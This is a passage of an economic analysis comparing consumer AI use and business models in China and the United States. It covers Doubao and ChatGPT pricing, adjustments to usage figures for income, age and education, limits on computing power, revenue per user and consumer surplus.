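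But ChatGPT and Gemini are also free to use, and each has more than a billion users. OpenAI's $8 plan is cheaper than Doubao's cheapest standard plan, although students in China can pay 38 yuan (about $6) for up to six months. US companies are not all cautious either, since Meta released its agent Muse nationwide for free.

Chinese companies can be cautious too. Like Tencent with Xiaowei, ByteDance first released its personal assistant, Xiaodou, to a limited group, by invitation only, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026).

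Chinese companies are also turning towards business customers. Yicai Global reported in August that ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were reorganising their AI products around office work, where they expect customers to be more willing to pay. ByteDance has since halved a team of about 50 people who worked on Doubao's chat product and moved some of them to work on making money from the app, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). In December it began offering companies AI "coworkers" that employees can share (TechNode's *ByteDance opens Doubao Work’s AI coworkers to enterprise customers* (2026)).

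### Culture or incentives?

Baidu and ByteDance both changed what they charged for AI assistants as their circumstances changed, which is evidence against a lasting Chinese product culture as the explanation for free assistants and giveaways. *豆包收费背后* (路雨晴, 2026) reports that Baidu began charging 59.9 yuan a month for a better version of its chatbot in November 2023 and withdrew the paid version in April 2025. By then DeepSeek was offering a strong model for free. ByteDance started with a free app and added paid plans once it had the largest audience and a very large computing bill.

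Competition and customers' reluctance to pay explain both changes. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told AFP that companies are fighting for users who are not yet used to paying (Channels TV, *ByteDance Rolls Out Paid Subscriptions For China’s Largest AI Chatbot*). Huxiu puts the monthly price Chinese users find acceptable at 48.3 yuan, well below Doubao's starting price of 68 yuan. People also have little reason to get used to paying while Qwen and Yuanbao remain free. Li Si said she would find another chatbot if Doubao charged her.

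Users' actual reaction to the price was milder. Lv reported in *ByteDance's AI App Doubao to Launch Paid Professional Version* that speculation about charges caused Doubao's first monthly fall in users, in May. The app lost 6.1 million users, less than 2% of its total, and reached a new record in June. People seem to tolerate a paid version as long as they can keep using the free one.

Chinese founders also behave differently when they expect customers to pay. Xie Yang, who founded the AI browser company Fellou, said he was launching in the United States first "because Americans are more willing to pay" (Nikkei Asia's *US versus China*). He presumably grew up with the same business culture as ByteDance's managers but chose a different market.

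A company's other income predicts its prices fairly well in both countries. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can pay for assistants out of advertising, games and shopping, and Meta and Google can do so out of advertising. The Chinese start-up Moonshot has no such business and charges between 49 and 699 yuan a month for Kimi, according to 龙, in *豆包正式推出收费版，三档定价、最高一年6000元，贵不贵？*. DeepSeek charges consumers nothing, and its founder's hedge fund has backed it. OpenAI fits the pattern less well, because it has no older business and still serves a huge number of people for free, but investors have covered the cost.

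Culture may still explain some things that incentives don't. Competition explains why a company would spend money to win users, but not why it would spend that money on milk tea during a holiday week. Alibaba and Tencent had won customers with red envelopes before, and their managers may have trusted a familiar method without checking whether chatbot users stay the way payment app users do.

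## Income, age, office work and computing power as explanations

GDP per head is about $83,000 in the United States and $12,600 in China. Americans are also more likely to have been to college, live in urban areas and do office work, and their AI companies have far more chips. These differences could produce a gap in AI use even if the two countries' companies, laws and opinions were identical, but analyses that attribute the gap to super apps or public trust rarely adjust for them.

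### Countries at China's income level

Misra and colleagues compared countries' GDP per head with Microsoft's AI User Share and found a Spearman correlation of 0.83. A value of 1 would mean that countries ranked in the same order on both measures.

Their data include ten economies with a GDP per head between $10,000 and $15,000.

| Economy | GDP per head | AI User Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic | $10,718 | 22.0% |
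| Serbia | $12,282 | 19.7% |
| Malaysia | $11,379 | 18.3% |
| Argentina | $14,187 | 17.8% |
| Mexico | $13,790 | 16.7% |
| Brazil | $10,295 | 15.6% |
| China | $12,614 | 15.4% |
| Türkiye | $13,106 | 13.4% |
| Kazakhstan | $12,919 | 12.7% |
| Russia | $13,817 | 7.6% |

The other nine average 16.0%. China is slightly below that, but the difference is smaller than the likely error in the estimates. By Microsoft's figures, Chinese AI use is typical for a country at its income level.

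AI use in the United States, at 26.3%, is the lowest among the nine economies in the data with a GDP per head above $60,000. The other eight range from 26.7% in Denmark to 58.6% in Singapore and average 39%. If China and the United States each matched the average of their peers, the American lead would be about 23 percentage points, twice the 11 points in the data. Misra and colleagues suggest that public sentiment, education, use at work or regulation might explain why the United States is below its peers.

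The gap has since grown. Microsoft's figures for the first quarter of 2026, as reported by The Star, are 31.3% for the United States and 16.4% for China. That 15-point gap is still smaller than income would predict, and not much larger than the 12-point gap between the Global North and the Global South in Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026).

Part of the correlation with income comes from the method, which multiplies AI use by a measure of how many people have computers. But *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which made no adjustment for devices, found that income also predicts use of Claude. It divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a score of 1 means average use. Singapore scored 4.57 and India 0.27. Claude is not available in China, so this index can't show whether people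 there use AI more or less than the country's income would predict.

CNNIC's survey figure of 36.5% for June 2025 would place China beside the United Kingdom and the Netherlands in Microsoft's ranking. That comparison is unfair, because Microsoft's estimates also run low for the United States, where Pew's figure is 1.6 times Microsoft's. Dividing CNNIC's figure by 1.6 gives 23%, which is still above all nine of China's peers. Microsoft may undercount phone users in Mexico or Brazil by more than it undercounts Americans, which would shrink China's lead over those countries. But if CNNIC's figure is roughly right, China probably uses more AI than its income suggests.

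Income seems to matter partly because it determines who is online. Misra and colleagues found that 23% of connected people used AI in the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, compared with 20% elsewhere. Raising the share of people online in China from 80% to 94%, roughly the American rate in Microsoft's data, would lift CNNIC's figure for AI use from 42.8% to about 50% if the newcomers used AI as much as everyone else online. They would almost certainly use it less, because more than half of the offline population aged six and over is at least 60, and CNNIC found that only about 18% of internet users that old had tried AI. Fewer than a fifth of those offline said it was because they lacked a device.

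### Schoolwork and leisure

Two countries with the same share of AI users can use it for different things. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) classified nearly 690,000 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. The conversations came from up to 250 regular users in each of 227 countries and territories.

Schoolwork was the main purpose for most users in two thirds of these places. It was more common in poorer countries (correlation with income of −0.64). Leisure (0.69) and household tasks such as cooking and personal finance (0.76) were more common in richer ones.

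China fits this pattern in one respect, since students make up 30% of its AI users. CNNIC also reports that 30% use AI for entertainment and 31% as an assistant for daily life. Without American answers to the same questions, those figures don't show whether leisure use is low.

Appel and colleagues found that in countries with less Claude use per head, people were more likely to hand over a complete task and less likely to work through it with the AI, even after adjusting for the kinds of tasks. If people in China behave similarly, income may explain some of the enthusiasm for agents that others attribute to Chinese culture. This is speculative, because the data include no users in mainland China.

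### China with an American population

AI use varied more by age than by anything else the OECD (2026) measured across its member countries, which are mostly rich. The gap between age groups was 54 percentage points, compared with about 21 between education levels, 21 between income groups and 4 between men and women.

A simple reweighting shows how much of the gap between the two countries age could explain. The table shows the share of each age group in China that uses AI, calculated from CNNIC's age breakdown of users in December 2025. For example, 42.8% of the population uses AI, and people in their twenties are 21.3% of users but 11% of the population, so 83% of them use it (42.8% × 21.3% ÷ 11%). The population shares of the age groups are approximate.

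| Age | Share of China's AI users | Share of China's population | Share of the group using AI | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 26.4% | 21% | 54% | 24% |
| 20–29 | 21.3% | 11% | 83% | 13% |
| 30–39 | 22.0% | 15% | 63% | 14% |
| 40–49 | 15.1% | 14% | 46% | 13% |
| 50–59 | 10.1% | 16% | 27% | 12% |
| 60 and over | 5.1% | 23% | 9% | 24% |

Applying China's rates of AI use by age to the American age mix gives 44%, about one point above China's actual 42.8%. AI use varies greatly with age within China, but age explains almost none of the gap between the countries because their age structures are similar. The calculation assumes that each age group's rate of use would stay the same if the population's age mix changed.

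Urban residence explains a little more of the gap. CNNIC's internet figures imply that about 68% of people in China live in urban areas, compared with roughly 80% of Americans. In the United States, Microsoft found that AI use averaged 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones. If rural people in China are also half as likely to use AI as urban people, about 51% of urban people and 25% of rural people use it, and China's overall rate would rise to 46% if the country were as urban as the United States. If the urban-rural gap in AI use is only as large as the gap in internet access, the overall rate would rise only to 44%.

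Education could matter most, though the calculation is less reliable. CNNIC reports that 38.6% of AI users, or about 232 million people, have at least a junior college education. Roughly 250 million people in China have had higher education, so more than nine in ten of them would have to be users, compared with about a third of everyone else. The rate for graduates seems too high, and CNNIC's sample may contain too many of them. If both rates were correct and a third of China's people had been to college, as in the United States, about 52% of people in China would use AI. Using the OECD's 21-point gap between education groups instead gives 46%.

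These adjustments can't be added together, because rural people in China also tend to be older and have less schooling. The differences are shrinking too. People under 40 made up 74.6% of China's AI users in June 2025, according to Newsgd, and just under 70% six months later.

### Desk jobs and computers

Someone who reads and writes at a computer all day has more tasks to give a chatbot than a bus driver does, and their employer often pays for the chatbot. People who learn to summarise reports with a chatbot at work may then use one at home, for example to summarise a tenancy agreement.

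CNNIC's breakdown of AI users by occupation fits this argument. Company managers and staff, professionals, and officials or other public employees together make up 29% of AI users. Farm workers, rural migrant workers and factory workers make up 5.5%, or about 33 million people, although farming alone employs around 160 million. Many of these workers are also older and less educated, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the job.

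Simply having a job seems to make less difference. In the OECD's data, 41% of employed people and 37% of unemployed people used generative AI, compared with three quarters of students.

Daepp and Slaughter found that the share of Copilot users who mainly used it for paid work or job hunting was somewhat lower in richer countries (a correlation of −0.38), which complicates the office-work explanation. Their data cover only a free chatbot, and office workers in rich countries may instead use a version that their employer provides. Even so, office work probably affects whether people start using AI more than what they later use it for.

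Measuring AI use on computers makes the effect of office work look larger. Microsoft's data can include an accountant who opens DeepSeek in a browser on Windows, but not a courier who talks to Doubao on a phone. Almost all of China's internet users go online with a phone, while only about a third use a desktop computer and a similar share use a laptop.

CNNIC found that 86% of AI users in China used it through apps in December 2025, and 34% through web pages. The web users number about 203 million, close to the 195 million that Misra and colleagues at Microsoft estimated for all AI users in China earlier that year. Their method tries to include phone use, so the match may be partly luck, but it is also what we would expect if the method mostly counted people who use AI in a browser.

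### How chips limit AI use

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, chips read the model's parameters from memory and do roughly two calculations for every parameter in use. DeepSeek's R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, so each token takes about 74 billion calculations.

China's daily use has reached 140 trillion tokens, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模超6亿人 日均词元调用量达140万亿* (欧阳, 2026). If every model needed as much computation per token as R1, this would require about 120 exaflops continuously (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). 央视新闻 puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, about 18 times as much. The margin is far smaller in practice because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, companies need spare capacity for busy hours, and many of the same chips are also used to train models and generate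 video.

Ordinary chat accounts for little of this token use. If each of Doubao's 181 million daily users used 10,000 tokens, enough for dozens of short answers, that would be 1.8 trillion tokens a day, or just over 1% of the total. A chip shortage is therefore a poor explanation for why someone in China doesn't use a chatbot, but a better one for limits on agents, which use many more tokens per task.

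The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing capacity, according to The Wire China. That is at least three times China's total and at least 12 times as much per person. But American data centres also serve ChatGPT and Gemini users around the world, so the difference per user is smaller.

American export controls are one reason for China's shortage of computing power. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell many advanced AI chips to China, and it also restricts sales of the machines that make them. Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote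 Access* (2026).

The rule is too new to have affected the usage figures, but it could delay new models. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

If computing power were short, users would see quotas, weaker free models and delayed features. Free Doubao has such limits, but so does free ChatGPT, so they are not good evidence of a specifically Chinese shortage. Tencent's decision to give every WeChat user an adequate assistant before a very capable one could reflect a shortage of chips, but it could also reflect concern that an agent would spend people's money badly.

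### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese companies have partly made up for the shortage with more efficient models. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Wire China that they were "squeezing out more efficiency out of much less compute" while keeping pace.

National totals are consistent with this. China's computing capacity grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026. Daily token use rose 4.7-fold, from 30 trillion in June 2025 to the 140 trillion reported in November 2026. The periods don't match exactly, and companies may have moved chips from training to answering questions, but use has grown faster than capacity.

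Some of the efficiency figures people quote are for training and don't measure the cost of each answer. CNNIC reports, for example, that the additional training for DeepSeek's R1 cost about $294,000. The cost of an answer depends more on the model's size. VibeThinker, from the social media company Weibo, has 1.5 billion parameters and would need about a twenty-fifth as many calculations per token as R1, but a model that small can't replace a general assistant for most tasks.

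China is also making more of its own chips. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports that the country's first home-grown cluster of 100,000 AI processors is in use, and CNNIC cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that China will be able to meet about half of its demand for such processors by 2027 or 2028. However, the number of processors is a poor measure of computing power unless each one is as fast as its American equivalent. American companies can also copy the efficient designs that Chinese developers publish, so these designs reduce the effect of China's shortage more than they reduce the American advantage.

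### How much is left to explain

Income alone predicts a larger American lead over China than Microsoft finds, so by Microsoft's figures, platforms, rules and culture aren't needed to explain why China is behind. Americans also use AI less than people in other rich countries do, and this needs explaining more than China's lag does. Distrust of AI is plausibly part of the reason.

CNNIC's figures show about the same level of use in both countries in 2025, but the reweighting suggests that China's would have been roughly 1 to 9 points higher with an American age structure, urban share or level of education. Something seems to have raised Chinese use above what we would expect from the country's population. Good free products are a likely reason, since use rose sharply after DeepSeek released R1.

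These factors explain the use of agents less well. Agents need far more computing power than chat, so a shortage of chips should have limited their use in China, yet the rush to install OpenClaw happened there. Cheap models helped, but promotion by companies and local governments probably mattered more than income or age.

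## Which companies earn money from consumer AI

According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026), OpenAI wanted its employees in December 2026 to work on raising revenue quickly instead of adding users. ChatGPT already had 1.2 billion weekly users, but OpenAI had lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. So leading in consumer AI won't necessarily make a country's companies profitable.

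People disagree about who will profit. If CFR's argument about agents is right, platforms such as Tencent and Alibaba stand to profit. Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee at China's industry ministry, told Beijing Daily that the main ways to earn money from AI are shopping referrals, advertising and finance. Platforms already have businesses in all three.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, attributes the company's growth to its frontier research and business products, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. Huang Qingchun, a business writer at Huxiu, thinks the most money is to be made in the cloud, where ByteDance sells computing and models to other companies. Guo Tao, an angel investor quoted by 路雨晴, warns that Chinese AI companies could easily fall into a price war over memberships. If they do, users will get most of the benefit.

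### Subscriptions

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly triple the figure a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). About half came from consumers. TechnoEdge's *OpenAI、四半期売上高が初の100億ドル突破、年換算500億ドルに。企業向けAIが牽引* (2026) reports more than 100 million paying subscribers, about 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide.

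The even split between consumers and businesses is consistent with OpenAI's growth figures. Consumer sales grew by 20% from the second quarter to the third, and business sales doubled. If each reached $5 billion, they started at about $4.2 billion and $2.5 billion, which add up to the $6.7 billion that OpenAI earned in the second quarter. But according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), Friar told shareholders in August that businesses already brought in most of the revenue, up from about 40% at the start of the year. The consumer share may therefore be slightly under half.

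By late July ByteDance had not disclosed how many people pay for Doubao. Morgan Stanley estimated that subscriptions would bring in between $101 million and $1.5 billion a year. The low figure is based on 0.3% of 345 million monthly users paying, and the high one on 3% of 525 million. Both come to a little under $100 a year per subscriber, so the bank seems to have assumed that nearly all subscribers buy the cheapest plan, which costs 688 yuan a year.

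Many Doubao users disliked the idea of paying. In a poll on the social network Weibo, 88,000 of 91,000 votes were against it, Huxiu reports. People who object to a price are more likely to vote in such a poll, so it is a poor guide to how many would pay. Early subscribers' complaints included waits of over two minutes at busy times and too little difference from the free version.

Some people found Doubao's paid plans worth the price. 路雨晴 interviewed an online seller who tests products on the side and pays 200 yuan a month for the middle plan. She says Doubao earns her at least an extra 2,000 yuan a month. A chemistry teacher at a private school pays for the 68-yuan plan to design virtual experiments, but finds it expensive. A blogger who uses the same plan to analyse rival accounts kept running out of her allowance after making a few spreadsheets.

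All three use Doubao for work. ByteDance designed the paid version for professional tasks, so its subscription income will be a poor measure of what people will pay for help in private life. OpenAI's figures probably have the same problem, because someone who buys ChatGPT with their own money to write reports for an employer may count as a consumer.

### Advertising

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the idea a last resort (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Most advertisers pay per click or by results, according to 财新网's *ChatGPT广告业务上线不足200天 年化经常性收入达10亿美元* (2026). OpenAI can therefore earn money from a question about running shoes if the user clicks on a shop's link, but it probably earns nothing from a question about trigonometry.

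In August this business reached an annualised revenue of $1 billion and had tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Annualised revenue is recent income scaled up to a full year, so one good week can inflate it. Friar put the figure at $2 billion before the holiday shopping season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. The higher figure may not last, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

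Even $3 billion a year in advertising income is only $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's weekly users, less than the cheapest subscription brings in over ten days. But advertising income had tripled in three months, and it comes from people who would never subscribe.

Huxiu says that ByteDance's advertising income from Doubao falls far short of the app's costs and that advertising suits AI assistants badly. Trust is part of the difficulty, because a user who asks which rice cooker to buy wants to know that no manufacturer paid for the answer.

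### Commission and the protection of older businesses

A company can also earn a commission when someone buys through its assistant. Doubao already has a feature that invites people to ask it before they buy on Douyin, and by June ByteDance was testing group-buying deals for local businesses. ByteDance owns both Douyin and Doubao, so it can keep the commission as well as sellers' advertising fees, while OpenAI has to share the income with outside shops.

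A company may also offer a free assistant to protect a business it already has. Google is the clearest case. It earned about $198 billion from advertising on Search and related services in 2024, according to Alphabet's annual report. If Google lost 1% of that income because people took their questions to ChatGPT instead, the loss would be about $2 billion a year, as much as ChatGPT's advertising was earning before the holidays. Gemini can therefore be worthwhile for Google even if it loses money, as long as it keeps people from leaving.

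This benefit is almost impossible to find in a company's accounts. Alphabet has traditionally reported Gemini subscriptions together with YouTube subscriptions and devices, and no company's accounts separately list revenue that it would otherwise have lost. Tencent's advertising revenue grew by 21% in the third quarter of 2025, which the company attributed partly to AI that chooses which advertisements people see. That income comes from consumer attention and AI, but does not depend on anyone using Tencent's chatbot.

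### What an answer costs

Social networks cost less to run per user as they grow, because their fixed costs are spread over more people. An AI assistant computes each answer anew, so its total cost rises with use. Huxiu reports that Doubao was handling 180 trillion tokens a day by June 2026 and estimates the cost at 130 to 240 million yuan a day. That would be 47 to 88 billion yuan a year, or $7 billion to $13 billion.

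The app alone can't be using that many tokens, since that would be about a million a day for each daily user. The total almost certainly includes tokens used by businesses that access ByteDance's models through its cloud, and those businesses pay for their tokens.

A rough estimate for chat alone is much lower. ByteDance has charged businesses 0.8 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens for its Doubao 1.6 model. If a daily user again accounts for 10,000 tokens, of which 2,000 are the model's answers, a day's chat costs about 0.022 yuan at those prices. For Doubao's 181 million daily users, that is about 4 million yuan a day, or 1.5 billion a year.

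These prices may be above or below what ByteDance spends, and the estimate leaves out voice calls, pictures, video and agents, which can cost much more. The app probably costs well over 4 million yuan a day and well under 240 million. Whether Doubao can cover its costs depends on where in that range they fall.

OpenAI's total costs are clearer, but harder to divide. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. With revenue of about $10 billion, OpenAI therefore spent about $20.9 billion, and its consumer revenue of $5 billion covered less than a quarter of that. The adjusted loss excludes another $2.6 billion in stock for employees, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026).

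But much of that spending goes on research, training new models and business customers, so OpenAI could earn more from each ChatGPT user than it spends on answering them and still make a large loss overall. Its loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 to $1.09 in one quarter, which is somewhat encouraging, but the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from consumers.

### Revenue per user at Doubao and ChatGPT

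Revenue per user is a service's income in a period divided by its users in that period. A comparison between Doubao and ChatGPT needs several assumptions:

- Doubao has 419 million monthly users, QuestMobile's September figure. One per cent of them pay, which is within Morgan Stanley's range, and all of them buy the cheapest annual plan at 688 yuan.
- Exactly half of OpenAI's $10 billion came from consumers. Advertising made up $250 million of that, a quarter of the annualised figure for August, and subscriptions made up the rest.
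- ChatGPT had 100 million subscribers and 1.2 billion users throughout the quarter.
- A dollar is worth 6.72 yuan, the rate 财新网 used in September.
- A company that sells through its assistant keeps 3% of the price. This rate is a guess, since neither company has published one for purchases through its assistant.

The last two rows show how much people would have to buy each month for the commission to equal the subscription income.

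| Per month | Doubao | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who pay | 1% (assumed) | 8.3% |
| Income per subscriber | 57 yuan ($8.53) | $15.83 |
| Subscription income per user | 0.57 yuan ($0.09) | $1.32 |
| Purchases per subscriber to match | 1,911 yuan ($284) | $528 |
| Purchases per user to match | 19 yuan ($2.84) | $44 |

On these assumptions, ChatGPT earns about 15 times as much subscription revenue per user as Doubao. Most of the difference comes from the larger share of ChatGPT users who pay, since its price is only about twice Doubao's. ChatGPT would earn 52 times as much per user if the share of Doubao users who pay matched Morgan Stanley's lowest figure, and 5 times as much if it matched the highest.

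The comparison slightly overstates ChatGPT's lead in income per user, because it counts ChatGPT's users weekly and Doubao's monthly. If ChatGPT had 1.5 billion monthly users, it would earn about $1.06 from each, still 12 times as much as Doubao. ChatGPT's income also comes from users worldwide. OpenAI probably earns more per user from Americans, who have higher incomes than most of its users, so a comparison limited to the two countries would likely show a wider gap.

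The figure of nearly $16 per ChatGPT subscriber is plausible because it falls between the prices of the $8 plan and ChatGPT Plus. Securities Daily's *豆包专业版开启分层付费订阅 国产大模型商业化提速* (2026) gives the price of Plus as over 130 yuan (about $19).

### How much shopping would replace a subscription

For commissions to match subscription income, users would have to spend that income divided by the commission rate. At a 3% commission, matching the 57 yuan a month from one Doubao subscriber would take about 1,900 yuan of monthly shopping through the chatbot, which is a lot for one person. Spread over all users, the required spending is only 19 yuan each, less than one of Alibaba's New Year vouchers. It would be about 11 yuan at a 5% commission and 57 yuan at 1%.

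The best argument for the platforms is that few people in China are likely to pay for an assistant, so a modest amount of shopping could bring in as much money as subscriptions. The subscription business is much stronger in the United States, where each ChatGPT user would have to buy $44 worth of goods a month for shopping to match it.

The Chinese target is harder to reach than it looks, partly because only extra purchases count. If someone asks Doubao about a rice cooker and then buys the one they would have found on Douyin anyway, ByteDance earns nothing extra. If half of the purchases are like this, the target doubles to 38 yuan.

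An agent can also use hundreds of thousands or even millions of tokens on a task, compared with thousands for a chat, according to CFR. If ordering a 19-yuan drink took 500,000 tokens, 5% of them output, processing the order would cost about 0.58 yuan at the Doubao 1.6 prices, slightly more than the 0.57 yuan ByteDance would earn in commission.

Selling a 3,000-yuan phone would earn a 90-yuan commission and perhaps take the same amount of computing as a takeaway order, so commissions suit expensive purchases much better than the cheap orders that companies like to demonstrate. An agent linked directly to shops should also need far fewer tokens than one that clicks through web pages.

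### Platforms pay before they earn

The Chinese platforms have a direct relationship with their customers, but this hasn't yet made AI profitable for them. ByteDance's net profit fell by more than 70% in 2025, and Huxiu names its spending on computing and AI research as one of the main causes. Alibaba and Tencent also gained little lasting use of Qwen and Yuanbao for the money they spent promoting them.

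Promotion costs much less than infrastructure. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. But most of that money is for serving businesses, so a good return on it would not show that Alibaba earns money from consumers who use Qwen.

It may be too early to tell whether platforms will win, since Amazon and the Chinese shopping sites also lost money for years before their size made them profitable. But the comparison is weakened by the higher cost of serving each additional AI user and by how quickly people can switch to another assistant. ByteDance does not seem to expect to earn much from Doubao soon. Huxiu reports that ByteDance will not make the share of Doubao users who pay a main target in 2026, and that it sees the paid version partly as a way to improve agents it can sell to businesses.

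Platforms can offer a free assistant for years because their older businesses can pay for it. This could drive out competitors and let the survivors raise prices, which is a reason to expect profits later but doesn't show that platforms are making them now.

### The best models earn most from businesses

Anthropic's results are strong evidence for the view that good models make money. Its revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its stock market filing, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion. Its operating loss was only $567 million, and its adjusted profit margin was 15%. The revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic includes everything its cloud partners sell on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

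They also provide little evidence about consumers, since Anthropic has far fewer personal users than ChatGPT, Gemini or Doubao. If more personal use meant more profit, the companies' order should be reversed.

OpenAI's consumer sales rose by a fifth in the third quarter, while its business sales doubled. Products for programming and cybersecurity contributed to the business growth, as did the agents called dots. Good models attract buyers, but employers seem to value them more than households do.

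Even the leading companies show signs of pressure on prices. The Straits Times lists aggressive price cuts among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery, and Anthropic's quarterly growth has slowed from more than 140% to 47%. OpenAI's investors have also had reason to doubt its forecasts. Landymore reports that the $50 billion of annualised revenue OpenAI announced in October was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, although the higher figure may have referred to the end of the year.

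### Chips and cloud computing

Suppliers get paid whether or not an AI company makes a profit. In the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, earned $31.9 billion on revenue of $57 billion. That profit is more than three times OpenAI's revenue a year later. Beijing Daily reports that AI chip rental prices rose sharply worldwide in 2026 and that storage prices rose too, so suppliers kept much of their power to set prices.

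Of the four predictions, this one has the best evidence so far. It applies only in part to consumer AI, because the same chips also train models and serve businesses. Nobody publishes how much of Nvidia's income comes from consumer use of AI assistants. The suppliers' profits also depend on customers that are losing money. If investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses, it would have to buy less computing, and its suppliers would soon earn less.

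In China, cloud companies are in a more difficult position than chip makers because price cuts can offset growth in demand. ByteDance's cloud arm, Volcano Engine, has over 1.1 million business and individual customers, according to Huxiu, and the number of companies that use more than a trillion tokens a year doubled to 200 in six months. But several Chinese developers have recently cut the prices of their general models, so a cloud company can sell far more tokens without earning much more.

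Chinese chip makers may gain from American export controls, because sales that would have gone to Nvidia can go to them instead, at least while their customers have no better choice. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that the delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips.

### Competition and cheap models

Gul counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three American companies at the frontier. In China, dozens of companies make competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi, the food delivery company Meituan and a university spin-off. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025, and within a year the series accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace. Meituan's LongCat reached the top three there within weeks of its release in June 2026.

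Developers struggle to charge much for a model when a delivery company can quickly build a good rival and doesn't need to make money from it. Open-weight models also push prices down, since their users don't have to pay the developer. This also affects the United States, where some companies have switched to DeepSeek and other Chinese suppliers to save money, according to Shen.

Low prices win users but bring in less revenue per token. CFR reports that the six most used models by token volume in early April were all Chinese. However, a developer that charges a tenth of the American price has to sell ten times as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

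Some prices are rising. Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, raised the prices it charges other companies three times in the first months of 2026, by more than 60% in total, and its subscription for programmers still sold out. Huxiu reports that ordinary models are getting cheaper while those that can handle difficult work are getting more expensive. Consumers mostly need ordinary models, so they should benefit from the competition more than businesses do.

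For now, subscribers, advertisers, investors and older businesses share the cost of providing free assistants. Zhang Yi of iiMedia thinks paid plans could end the price war in China. That would require most of the big companies to start charging at about the same time, and as of June, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were still offering their assistants for free.

### The warning about overvalued companies

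Competition helps explain the warning at the Shenzhen summit in June 2026 that Chinese AI firms look increasingly overvalued. The warning matters most for companies with little income besides AI, such as Zhipu and MiniMax, which both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

According to its prospectus, MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and lost about $512 million, though part of the loss came from a change in the value of its preferred shares. About 70% of the revenue came from consumer products, such as its companion app Talkie, and most of it came from outside China. Zhipu, which sells mainly to businesses, had revenue of about 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and lost about 2.4 billion yuan.

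Relative to its revenue, MiniMax looked very expensive compared with OpenAI and Anthropic. Its offer price valued it at roughly $6.5 billion, about 90 times its 2025 revenue if sales continued at the rate of the first nine months, and its shares doubled on their first day. OpenAI's latest funding round values it at $1.25 trillion, 25 times its annualised revenue, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion, about 17 times.

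Fast growth can justify a high price. MiniMax's revenue had nearly tripled in a year, and if it kept growing at that rate, its price-to-revenue ratio at the offer price would fall below OpenAI's within two years. But it would have to do so while ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent offer similar products for free. Most of MiniMax's customers also live outside China, which matters to investors who buy its shares because the country has more than 700 million AI users.

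## What wide consumer use adds to a national economy

A country can gain from consumer AI in two ways. Its people may be better off because a free assistant saves them time or helps them understand a doctor's letter. Its economy may also grow faster if people who use AI at home become more productive at work or if their use helps local companies build better products. People who compare user numbers often assume that wide use brings both gains.

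### What free assistants are worth to their users

Consumer surplus is the benefit users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. If someone would pay up to $20 a month for a chatbot but uses the free version, the surplus is $20 a month. Almost none of this surplus appears in gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces. A free chatbot adds to GDP only indirectly, for example through the advertisements its owner sells. It can also reduce GDP if a family stops paying a tutor because the chatbot explains the homework well enough.

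*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the surplus directly. In March 2026, the researchers asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated that half of users would accept about $11. They put the average at $124.50, because a minority want far more.

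They then multiplied the average by the number of users aged 18 to 64 and by twelve months:

$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

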